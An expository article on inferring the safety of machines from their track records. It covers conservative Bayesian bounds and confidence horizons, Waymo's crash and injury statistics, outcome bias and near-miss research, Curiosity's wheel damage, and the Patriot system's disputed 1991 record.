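| 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.968 |
| 0.5 | 0.949 |
| 0.69 | 0.940 |
| 0.9 | 0.963 |
| 1 | 1.000 |

The lowest value is 0.94, at x = 0.69, which matches Bishop and colleagues' figure. For a drone with 50 clean flights, this means a fault that causes a failure about once in 135 flights. Such a fault had a 69% chance of causing no failures in those 50 flights, and it has an 84% chance of causing at least one in the next 250. A fault that caused failures more often would probably have been noticed already, and one that caused them less often would be less likely to cause one in the next 250 flights.

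The forecast of 94% is far higher than the 17% that the uniform prior gave for the same 250 flights. Most of the difference comes from P. Before the first flight, the assessor was already 90% sure that the drone had no fault, so she could count on at least a 90% chance of survival over any period. The 50 flights raised that minimum to 94%.

The power company can't justify using a P of 0.9 for its own drone. On one flight the drone missed a live cable only because a gust died down, so it is not fault-free. Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to be confident that an ordinary self-driving car is perfect either. They suggest that an assessor could instead use her confidence that the failure rate is below some very low limit, provided the forecast covers a short enough period that failures at that rate would add almost no risk. Their method works best for machines with simple tasks in closed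 surroundings, such as a driverless truck in an open-cast mine.

### The confidence horizon

An operator can also use the formula in reverse, to find how much future operation the record supports at the confidence she wants. Bishop and colleagues call this amount the confidence horizon. The table uses figures from their paper to show how large P has to be for horizons of different lengths.

| Future operation as a multiple of past | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
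|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

For a short horizon, an assessor who starts out 50% confident can use the record to reach 95% confidence. For a horizon 100 times as long as the record, she has to be about 95% confident before considering the record, because it adds almost nothing. Bishop and colleagues write that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air", and Littlewood and Strigini's argument therefore still holds.

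The horizon is an amount of operation, such as 250 flights, so a larger fleet reaches it sooner. One drone flying once a week would take nearly five years to make 250 flights, but ten such drones would take 25 weeks.

If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the fleet's total operation grows with the square of time. The fleet reaches k + 1 times its past operation when it is √(k + 1) times its current age, so the horizon in calendar time is √(k + 1) − 1 times the past. For k = 5, a year of clean operation supports about a year and five months more, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size.

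In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, for a total of 120 vehicle-months. With k = 5, the horizon is five times that, or 600 vehicle-months, which the five vehicles would take ten years to use up. If the operator then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the time to use up the same 600 vehicle-months drops abruptly to about ten months. If the operator instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

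This is easy to overlook because a growing fleet usually looks like a sign of success. The operator has more machines and a longer record than ever, but that record may support her confidence only until an earlier date than before.

### Learning at the public's risk

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to using mishap-free driving to learn whether the cars are safe. A company that tests safety this way on public roads puts other people at risk, including pedestrians who did not volunteer. If the cars turn out to be dangerous, the company learns this when pedestrians are hurt.

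Bishop and colleagues reply that a company can limit this risk by expanding in stages. In their example, a company is 80% confident that its cars meet a very low accident rate, and it wants at least a 90% chance of no mishap in each stage. That gives k = 3. After one test car has driven for a month without a mishap, the company may run three cars in the second month and nine in the third. If the fleet then stays at nine, its 13 vehicle-months without a mishap support 39 more, which nine cars would complete in about 4.3 months.

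This seems a good answer for every stage except the first. Before the first month there is no record, so the company has only its 80% prior confidence, and the worst-case chance of a mishap is 20%, twice the company's own limit. That month needs some other protection, such as a trained driver who can take over. The calculation also assumes that the 80% is an honest estimate, but the people who supply it may well work for the company that wants to expand. Even a correct limit on the risk doesn't address the consent part of Koopman's objection.

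Koopman and colleagues favour continuous assessment, in which a company tracks accidents and warning signs such as near misses, and improves its cars in response. A company that does this can learn about a danger before anyone is hurt.

Delaying deployment can also do harm, since human drivers kill people every day. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, cites a RAND study which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. But that argument applies only to cars already safer than human drivers, and the early miles are supposed to show whether they are.

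### What the formulas assume

All these formulas treat missions as independent, like coin tosses, but real missions often share conditions. If the drone made its 50 flights over ten weeks, and each week's weather determined whether all of that week's flights would succeed or one would crash, the company has observed only ten independent trials. The 95% upper bound on the chance of a crash would then be 26% per week.

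Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, built doubts about whether test results are independent into conservative Bayesian inference. They found that unless an assessor has a certain amount of confidence before testing starts, more and more good results will eventually lower her confidence. This can happen because a very long clean run fits a safe system, but also an unsafe system that has been in one long stretch of easy conditions. In some cases, a clean record supports less confidence than a record with some failures.

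The formulas also assume that the machine and its surroundings stay the same, so a software update or a move to busier roads makes the forecast less reliable. They further assume that the records include every failure. If the power company had left one crash out of its log of 50 flights, the correct upper bound would be 9.1% instead of 5.8%.

Even a log that contains every failure can mislead if it lacks detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines this problem for a self-driving car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by not intervening when there is. A coarse log records both errors as "failure", while a detailed log distinguishes them.

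Both logs support the same confidence as long as the monitor has never failed, but after a single failure the missing detail matters. In one scenario, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, which give the assessor 95% confidence in a certain limit on its error rate, and then it makes a mistake. An assessor with the detailed log needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain that confidence. An assessor with the coarse log would calculate that she needs about a thousandth as many. Under weaker assumptions about how a good monitor behaves, no number of further successes is enough for the assessor who knows the type of error.

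An assessor whose log records a monitor's failures, but not which of the two errors each one was, regains confidence too soon after a failure. A good monitor might almost never make one of those errors, so a failure of that kind is strong evidence that the monitor is not a good one. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every mix of errors that fits the log and using the lowest. Their numbers are illustrative, and their analysis covers only missing labels, not wrong labels or uncertain counts, but it shows that a poor log can make an assessor too optimistic even when she uses a cautious method.

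### What Waymo's miles support

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The total had been 127 million nine months earlier, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). More than half of the miles therefore come from those nine months.

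The number of crashes can mislead when a fleet is growing fast. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as the fleet expanded, although the rate per mile had fallen.

#### Minor crashes

Waymo's cars have driven more than enough miles to compare their rate of minor crashes with that of human drivers, but the two groups' crashes are not counted the same way. Waymo has to report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage, while human drivers fail to report about 60% of crashes that only damage property. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour. Many human drivers would never report such a bump, so a simple comparison of reported crashes makes Waymo look worse than it is.

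An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Over that distance, Waymo would have had around 64 crashes and human drivers about 200, a difference too large to be luck. The advantage may not hold in every city, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception.

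#### Injuries

The table compares Waymo's rates with Waymo's own estimates for human drivers in the same areas, per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

In a post from September 2026, Waymo called the data "unequivocal". The number of miles seems to justify that word for injuries in general, since the rates imply about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Some uncertainty remains about the comparison itself, because the human figure includes an estimate of unreported injury crashes and the analysis covers city streets but not freeways.

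Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, also reported that Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Waymo answers that its count includes injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes in which airbags opened fell by as much as crashes with injuries, so empty seats probably explain only a small part of the difference.

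Serious injuries are rarer, so there is less evidence about them. Waymo's figures imply only about three crashes with a serious injury or a death in 271.3 million miles, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 0.03 per million miles, still far below the human rate of 0.21. Across all five areas together, the claim is well supported.

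The evidence is weaker for single cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because its cars had no such crashes there. The rule of three shows how differently we should treat these results.

| City | Millions of miles | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
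| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, Waymo's record of no serious crashes is strong evidence that its cars are in fewer of them than human drivers over the same distance. In Austin, the record is just enough to support that conclusion. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had a 15% chance of driving as far as Waymo's cars have there without a serious crash, so the record does not yet show any advantage.

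#### Deaths

Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if nobody has died. Waymo reports deaths only as part of its category of serious injury or worse, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. That category contains about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal, apart from any whose police report Waymo could not obtain in time.

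Kalra and Paddock also give a formula for records that contain failures. The table applies it to each possibility, using their rate for human drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Miles needed to bring the bound down to 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
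| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

On this measure, even a perfect record up to June 2026 would have fallen just short. The human rate is also a rough benchmark, because it dates from 2013 and covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country, while Waymo's cars drive mostly in cities.

Prior knowledge could reduce the number of miles needed or greatly increase it. The assessor who was initially 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers needed only 69 million miles without a death, about a quarter of Waymo's total. But if there has been one death, the worst-case formula of Zhao and colleagues requires about 1.6 billion miles. Their assumptions allow that a good car may practically never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence against the car being good. Most assessors would probably find that too severe, because even an excellent car can be in a fatal crash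 that another driver causes.

Waymo's cars can reach the classical mileage figures in a practical amount of time. Waymo reports that they drive over 4 million miles a week, so they can cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 would take 12.5 years. If there had been one fatal crash by June 2026 and no more followed, Waymo's cars would reach the 435 million miles required in that case in about April 2027.

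## When a lucky escape is counted as a success

The company logged the drone's four near misses as successes, so the bounds and forecasts include them as successes. People often treat a lucky escape as a success even when they know how close it was. Psychologists trace this partly to outcome bias, the habit of judging by results when there is a more direct way to judge quality.

### Judging a decision by its result

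*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on this habit. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct) and were told to evaluate the thinking behind it.

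The physician knew the same things in both versions, so the two ratings should match. In the first experiment, 20 students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven matched pairs of medical cases, a good result raised ratings by 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

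Twenty students is a small sample, and each saw both versions of every case, so some repeated their earlier answers. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online and showed each person only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90.

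The online participants also had different views on whether outcomes should count. Their average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale, with higher scores meaning that they should, and only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). So most people in the larger study rated the decision in line with their own principle, and only a few contradicted it.

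A participant might suspect that a physician knew more than the description revealed. Baron and Hershey removed that possibility in their third experiment, in which 40 people judged choices between gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. Participants were told that the person choosing had no extra information. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Ratings also depended on the result of the gamble when he turned it down. Taking the $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

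The fifth experiment comes closest to an operator's decision about whether to use a machine again. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let another student keep choosing gambles for them. The other student had drawn one card from an ordinary deck, with 26 red and 26 black cards, and one from a "mystery deck" with unknown proportions. Each red card paid both students $20.

In one version, the other student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. When both cards were red, 13 participants became more willing to let that student decide and one became less willing. When both were black, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the student who lost with two black cards had made the better choice, because a red card from the mystery deck suggests that it holds plenty of red cards and is a reason to stay with it, while a black card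 is a reason to switch.

Baron and Hershey found only part of the cause. A death on the operating table draws attention to the risk of death, so arguments against operating may seem weightier afterwards. Participants' ratings of those arguments fitted this explanation for only some kinds of decision. Another reason, for a few participants in the fourth experiment, was that they regarded luck as a lasting trait of the physician. Some people do seem to expect luck to continue, so an operator who calls a drone "a lucky machine" may be only half joking.

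### A machine's error that does no harm

These experiments were about judging people. Yang and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens to trust in a machine. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of 40 trials, they then picked which of two similar pictures they had seen before. They answered alone, saw a computer aid's recommendation, and gave a final answer. The screen showed whether that final answer was right, and they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant.

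Participants had only two pictures to choose from, so a participant who knew whether her final answer was right could also work out whether the aid had been right. She did not need to judge the aid by her own result. The table shows the average change in trust after each combination of answers.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
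| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

Two further combinations were too rare to analyse, because hardly anyone rejected advice that agreed with their first answer.

The first two rows show the outcome bias. The aid made the same mistake in both, but participants' trust fell about a quarter less when they ignored the advice and got the answer right. After correct advice, the final result made no significant difference to trust (1.6 against 1.9). Yang and colleagues suggest that participants gave the aid too little credit when it had just saved them from a mistake because they were protecting their self-esteem.

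Participants also compared the aid with themselves. Correct advice raised trust more when their first answer had been wrong (1.9) than when it had been right (1.2). Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when their first answer had been right, but that difference was only marginally significant.

The evidence for outcome bias here is weaker than the evidence from the gambles, because the first two rows differ in more than the result. In the first row, the participant gave up a correct answer on the aid's advice, while in the second she kept her own. Participants chose whether to follow the advice, so those who followed it may have trusted the aid more at that moment and had more trust to lose.

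The gap is also only 1.3 points out of 100, although it could add up. An aid that was right 70% of the time made 12 mistakes in 40 trials. If a skilled user caught all 12, her skill might leave the aid's reputation about 16 points higher than if she had caught none.

### NASA staff and a simulated rover

Dillon and Tinsley studied errors that were harmless because of luck, not because a person caught them. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The manager who had a near miss received about the same ratings as the one whose mission succeeded, and both received significantly higher ratings than the one whose mission failed. The NASA participants knew spaceflight, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

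Participants rated the near miss like the success. If the managers made the same decisions, the near miss should instead be rated like the failure, even though the near-miss manager did not lose a spacecraft. A judge who looked only at the decisions would rate all three managers alike, and one who also counted the trouble that came to light would mark down both the near miss and the failure.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether news of near misses changes what people do. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover and entered its operations each day. They all received data on past failures and estimates of the damage its wheels might suffer, and student participants could earn payoffs. Only one of the two groups also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, and that group was more inclined to take the riskier option.

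One explanation is that they had learned something. If rovers have come through several storms intact, perhaps storms are less dangerous than estimated. How far an operator should lower her estimate depends on how much data it is based on. Suppose she believes that a storm breaks a wheel 20% of the time, and then hears that a rover came through three storms intact. If her 20% comes from only ten earlier storms, two of which broke a wheel, the combined record is two in 13, and her estimate should fall to about 15%. If it comes from 100 storms, 20 of which broke a wheel, her estimate should fall only to 19.4%.

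Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this kind of updating didn't fully account for the riskier choices. They distinguish felt risk, how dangerous a situation seems, from calculated risk, the probability a person would state. News of near misses lowered felt risk but not necessarily calculated risk. An operator can therefore write "20%" in her risk assessment and still drive into the storm, because that risk no longer worries her. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that felt risk comes from quick association with past experience, and calculated risk from following rules.

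If they are right, giving operators a more accurate probability may do little good, since they may already have the correct one.

Studies outside the laboratory task found similar effects. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that the same researchers, working with Matthew Cronin, found that both risk professionals and members of the public took less protective action against floods or hurricanes after a near miss. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes evidence of outcome bias in how pilots judge close calls.

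### "It held" and "it almost failed"

A near miss doesn't always make people bolder. After the drone missed the live cable, one of the company's pilots might have said that the drone had coped with a bad gust, while another might have said that they had nearly lost it. Both remarks fit the flight data, but the first pilot would be more likely to fly in the same wind the next day.

Tinsley and colleagues tested these two readings in three settings: evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants ranged from novices to people with expertise in the hazard. When they saw past near misses as "disasters that did not occur", they underestimated the danger and took more risk, for example by doing without protective measures. The effect reversed, and they took more precautions, when they saw the near misses as "disasters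 that almost happened".

These are the resilient and vulnerable readings that AIHA describes, and the resilient one is much more common. Most people see a near miss as a false alarm until something bad happens. According to AIHA's article, safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely seeing it as a warning beforehand. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures how strongly a person leans towards one reading or the other.

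The two readings are harder to defend as rational than the rover choices were, because a person who hears about an escape has at least received some new information. Someone who takes more risk after one description of an escape and less after another is responding to the description. The hazard is the same, so at least one of the two responses must be wrong.

Operators can also be wrong to see a near miss as a sign that a system is vulnerable. For example, a pilot might ground a drone that stopped just short of a cable, even though its collision sensor prevented the crash.

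The evidence from real disasters is mixed. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina. When Hurricane Fran followed, Dow and Cutter found no sign that the earlier miss had led people to dismiss the new warning. People who have just watched a storm strike the neighbouring state may find it easy to see their own escape as luck.

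Misreading near misses matters because they are often the only warning before an accident. Tinsley has written that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses, so organisations often had useful information and didn't act on it. An operator still can't tell from this how likely any one near miss is to precede a disaster, because she would also need to know how many led to nothing. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that NASA made more use of near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project.

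### A robo-adviser in a good or a bad market

Luck can also affect a record without any near miss. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) studied trust in a robo-adviser, a program that invests a customer's money with little or no human involvement. They asked 520 people online to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to give any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. On average, participants handed over about €55,000.

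One group of participants had a robo-adviser but were told nothing about its quality. A second group had one that an inspection agency had certified, and a third had one that a mathematical proof had shown to work correctly. A fourth group had a certified human adviser. Participants then learned how their money had done over five years. Half had gained 10% a year, enough to turn €50,000 into about €80,500. The other half had lost 3% a year, which would have left about €42,900. Tausch and colleagues assigned the gains and losses at random and told participants that both the market and the adviser's strategy had contributed to the result.

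People who had gained money trusted the adviser much more than those who had lost it, by 1.25 standard deviations. On a seven-point scale, winners rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 and losers at 3.42. The certificate and the proof made no significant difference to trust. On a scale from 1 to 5, before the results came in, the three robo-advisers scored 3.16 with no quality information, 3.06 with a certificate and 3.04 with a proof.

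Tausch and colleagues find this worrying because they regard a proof as better evidence of quality than one investment result, which depends on many other things. Their criticism of how far trust moved is fair, but it was reasonable for trust to move somewhat, because the materials named strategy as one cause of the result. A loss was therefore some evidence of a poor strategy, and participants had no way to separate the strategy's effect from the market's.

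The proof concerned whether the program followed a customer's goals and attitude to risk, and a program could do that perfectly and still choose poor investments. Participants who mainly wanted good returns therefore had some reason to give the proof little weight, although Tausch and colleagues think many didn't understand what formal verification was. The money was also imaginary, and people with real savings at stake might have studied the quality information more carefully.

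In the fairest test, participants would have learned how comparable investments had done over the same five years. A gain of 10% a year is poor if the market rose by 15% a year. Tausch and colleagues suggest giving customers that kind of comparison.

### When results are good evidence

Operators who judge by results are often doing the best they can. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is legitimate evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Someone who hears only that a space shuttle was lost can reasonably suspect that someone made a bad decision. Results are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators. A drone manufacturer has a motive to praise its products, so a company that buys them would be unwise to ignore how the flights turn out.

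Results are also informative over a long run. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, participants didn't know how reliable their aid was, yet they came to trust the better aids more, despite small biases in single ratings. After the fortieth trial, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

A player who draws a red card from the mystery deck learns something because she doesn't know what the deck contains, but she learns nothing by drawing one from the ordinary deck, because she already knows that half its cards are red. Outcome bias is the error of treating an ordinary deck as a mystery deck. An operator makes this error when she knows directly how the machine performed but lets the result override that knowledge.

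An invented example shows the size of the error. Suppose the power company's drone is either well built or badly built. A well-built drone drifts dangerously close to a cable on one flight in 100, and a badly built one on one flight in ten. Once that close, either drone has an even chance of crashing, depending only on the wind. Neither can crash in any other way. Before a flight, the company is 90% confident that its drone is well built. The table shows how confident the company should be afterwards.

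| What the company learns | Chance if well built | Chance if badly built | Confidence that it is well built |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone came back | 99.5% | 95% | 90.4% |
| The drone crashed | 0.5% | 5% | 47% |
| The drone came back after a near miss | 0.5% | 5% | 47% |

The near miss should lower the company's confidence in the drone exactly as much as a crash would, even though a crash is far more expensive. In both cases the drone drifted close to a cable, which a badly built drone does ten times as often as a well-built one. Once a drone is that close, the wind determines whether it crashes, and the chance is the same for both kinds of drone.

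The difference is much larger over 50 flights. If the company has only the log, which shows that the drone came back every time, its confidence that the drone is well built should rise from 90% to 99%. If it also knows from the flight data that four of those flights were near misses, its confidence should fall to 7%. A badly built drone that came back from all 50 flights would have had two or three near misses on average, while a well-built one would most likely have had none, so four near misses point strongly to a badly built drone. An operator who has seen the flight data and is still as confident as one who has only the log is making a serious mistake.

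### The drone's four escapes

The company can also use the near misses to estimate how many drones it should expect to lose. Suppose that on each of the four flights the drone had an even chance of being lost, and that the four were independent. The chance that all four ended well was:

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16

The company thus had a 15 in 16 chance of losing at least one drone, but its log lists no losses. Its expected losses over the 50 missions were 4 × ½, or two drones, assuming it would replace each lost drone with an identical one and keep flying.

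Two losses in 50 missions is a crash rate of 4%. That is consistent with the crash-free log, which could rule out only rates above about 5.8%. But at 4% per flight, the chance that the next 50 flights all succeed is 13%, compared with about one half under the succession formula.

The result depends on the estimate that a near miss has an even chance of ending in a loss. If the company knows from wind measurements that such gusts die down half the time, the case is like the ordinary deck, and four lucky returns are no reason to change the figure. If it has no idea how dangerous these situations are, the case is like the mystery deck, and the four returns are evidence about the risk. Starting from a uniform prior, four escapes out of four would lower the estimated chance of loss in the next near miss from one half to one sixth. With near misses on 8% of flights, the company should then expect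 to lose a drone about once in 75 flights. Few companies would accept that risk over a busy road, even though it is the more generous estimate.

Four near misses are also too few to estimate their true rate precisely, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19% of flights. If each near miss had an even chance of ending in a crash, the crash rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

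The estimate is likely to be too optimistic, because whoever makes it usually knows that the drone came back. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had ended gave that ending a higher probability than people who didn't know. This hindsight bias can distort the calculation before outcome bias affects how people judge the result. An engineer who knows that the gust died down may put the chance of a loss at 30% when it was 50%. She would then report 1.2 expected losses instead of two, and a 24% chance of four safe returns instead of 6%.

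## Missions that succeed but cause damage or loss

Near misses are easy to overlook because they cause no damage. But even when a successful mission leaves a repair bill or casualties, operators can draw the wrong conclusion from it. On eight of its 50 flights, the power company's drone finished the inspection but something broke. Suppose that each time the damage was to the drone itself, such as a broken landing leg, and that mechanics repaired it before the next flight.

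The company could interpret these flights in three ways. It could count them as successes, since the photographs came back and repairs are an ordinary expense. It could take them as a warning and change how it uses the drone. Or it could take them as proof that the drone is tough enough to finish more inspections, since it has already finished eight with broken parts.

In the Beta model, with weights of 1 for a success and 3 for a failure, the operator's trust after 50 flights is 0.98 if she counts the eight flights as successes and 0.63 if she counts them as failures.

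Only the eight damaged flights are evidence of whether the drone can survive damage. It survived all eight, but the 95% upper bound on the chance that such damage brings it down is still 31%. Under a uniform prior, the estimated chance is 10%. Since something breaks on 16% of flights, the company should expect, on that estimate, to lose a drone to damage about once in 62 flights.

Any of the three readings can be correct, depending on what caused the damage and how much worse it could have been.

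### Curiosity's wheels

NASA's rover Curiosity landed on Mars in August 2012 on six aluminium wheels with skin 0.75 millimetres thick, the thinnest its makers could machine. *Assessing Mars Curiosity Rover Wheel Damage*, by Rankin, Patel and colleagues, says the engineers needed to save weight and limit the load on the suspension during landing.

On October 2, 2013, a photograph showed a puncture in the Curiosity rover's left front wheel. This raised no concern because the team expected some wear, according to NASA's *Premature Wear of the MSL Wheels*. On November 24, new photographs showed a rip larger than any seen in tests. *Curiosity wheel damage* (Lakdawalla, 2014) reports that Matt Heverly, who drove the rover, later called that the worst day of the mission. He knew then that the team would have to drive very differently.

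The wheel damage had not stopped the rover from going anywhere, but the operators took it as a warning because they had test results to compare it with. They had treated the damage as routine while it stayed within what they expected.

The main cause of the wheel damage turned out to be sharp rocks fixed in the ground. A wheel can rest on such a rock without harm, but when it catches on one, the other five wheels push it onto the point. Engineers had missed this because they tested the wheels' lifetime one wheel at a time on smooth artificial ground.

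*Modeling risk perception for mars rover supervisory control*, by Stimpson, Cummings and colleagues, compares how people operated the rover before and after they discovered the damage. It identifies four things that changed with their perception of risk: how far the rover travelled, how often they used its autonomous navigation, how heavily they weighted dangerous terrain, and how they planned the mission. Papers from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover, give details of each change.

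- **Distance.** After the first year, the team had begun to drive as fast and as far as possible, according to Rankin, Maimone and colleagues, in *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years*. Once they knew about the damage, they typically kept drives under 30 metres, because they couldn't pick out dangerous rocks in photographs beyond that.
- **Autonomous navigation.** The rover's AutoNav software chooses its own path around obstacles, so operators had used it to extend drives into terrain they hadn't seen. They formally restricted it on the mission's 516th Martian day and allowed it again in all types of terrain on the 1,781st, more than three and a half years later.
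- **Terrain.** The team began to rate types of ground from 1 to 10 for the damage they were likely to cause. Rippled sand scored 1, and rough rock with many embedded stones scored 7 to 10.
- **Planning.** Route planners chose softer ground where they could. In tests without a driver to steer around rocks, the worst terrain destroyed a wheel in about 8 kilometres, while smooth sand did no damage.

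AutoNav had not malfunctioned. It could steer around large obstacles but could not reliably recognise the sharp rocks that pierced the wheels. The operators restricted its use because the wheels were vulnerable, so the restriction is poor evidence that their opinion of the software had fallen.

The wheels were only one reason for slower driving. The rover became partly stuck on day 672 and struggled in rippled sand around day 710, and Rankin and colleagues say both events made the team more cautious. Some drives were still long, including the longest of the first seven years, which covered 142.5 metres on day 665.

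When operators act on a warning, it can look afterwards like a false alarm, and their response like an overreaction. An earlier forecast was for 14 broken treads on a single wheel after 24 kilometres, but by August 2021 the rover had driven 26.3 kilometres and had four broken treads across all its wheels. The operators had spent years avoiding sharp rocks, and since day 1,678 they had mostly used new software that adjusted each wheel's speed to the ground. The rover had also moved onto softer rock, and Rankin and colleagues find it hard to separate the effect of the software from that of the easier terrain.

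JPL eventually concluded that the rover's wheels could take a lot of damage. The rover's survival alone would not have supported this conclusion, but JPL's engineers had also driven test wheels until they failed, and had found no loss of driving performance until all 19 treads on a wheel were broken. The team gradually extended the distance between full wheel inspections from about 100 metres to 1,000.

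### Patriot's reputation after 1991

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. It fires only when a person authorises the shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Hawley, who worked with such systems for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that early studies, some of them his own, found the automatic mode unsuitable for use against aircraft because it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

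In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Scuds arrive too fast for people to manage each step of the defence, so crews switched the Patriot air defence system to automatic mode. The US Army was proud of Patriot's performance after the war, but nobody could establish how well it had worked.

Patriot's project manager put its success rate against the Scuds at 70%. In April 1992 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) that the two main documents behind that figure did not support it. In a second report with the same title that September, GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed target in only about 9% of cases. The best evidence was a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments in it. In another 16% the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. Theodore Postol, a professor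 and critic of the system, studied 140 television videos and concluded that Patriot had destroyed no Scud warheads, according to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992).

The 9% is the share of cases with strong evidence of success, so it is not an estimate of the success rate. Patriot may also have hit Scuds whose wreckage nobody found, but the Army had not collected the data needed to find out. A broken Scud was weak evidence of an interception, because some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up in flight and landed as duds.

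The Patriot's worst known failure of the Gulf War came at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, where a Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a software error that made the system's tracking less accurate the longer it ran. After running for more than 100 hours, the battery was searching for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. GAO also found that, two weeks before the attack, Army officials had received Israeli data showing some loss of accuracy.

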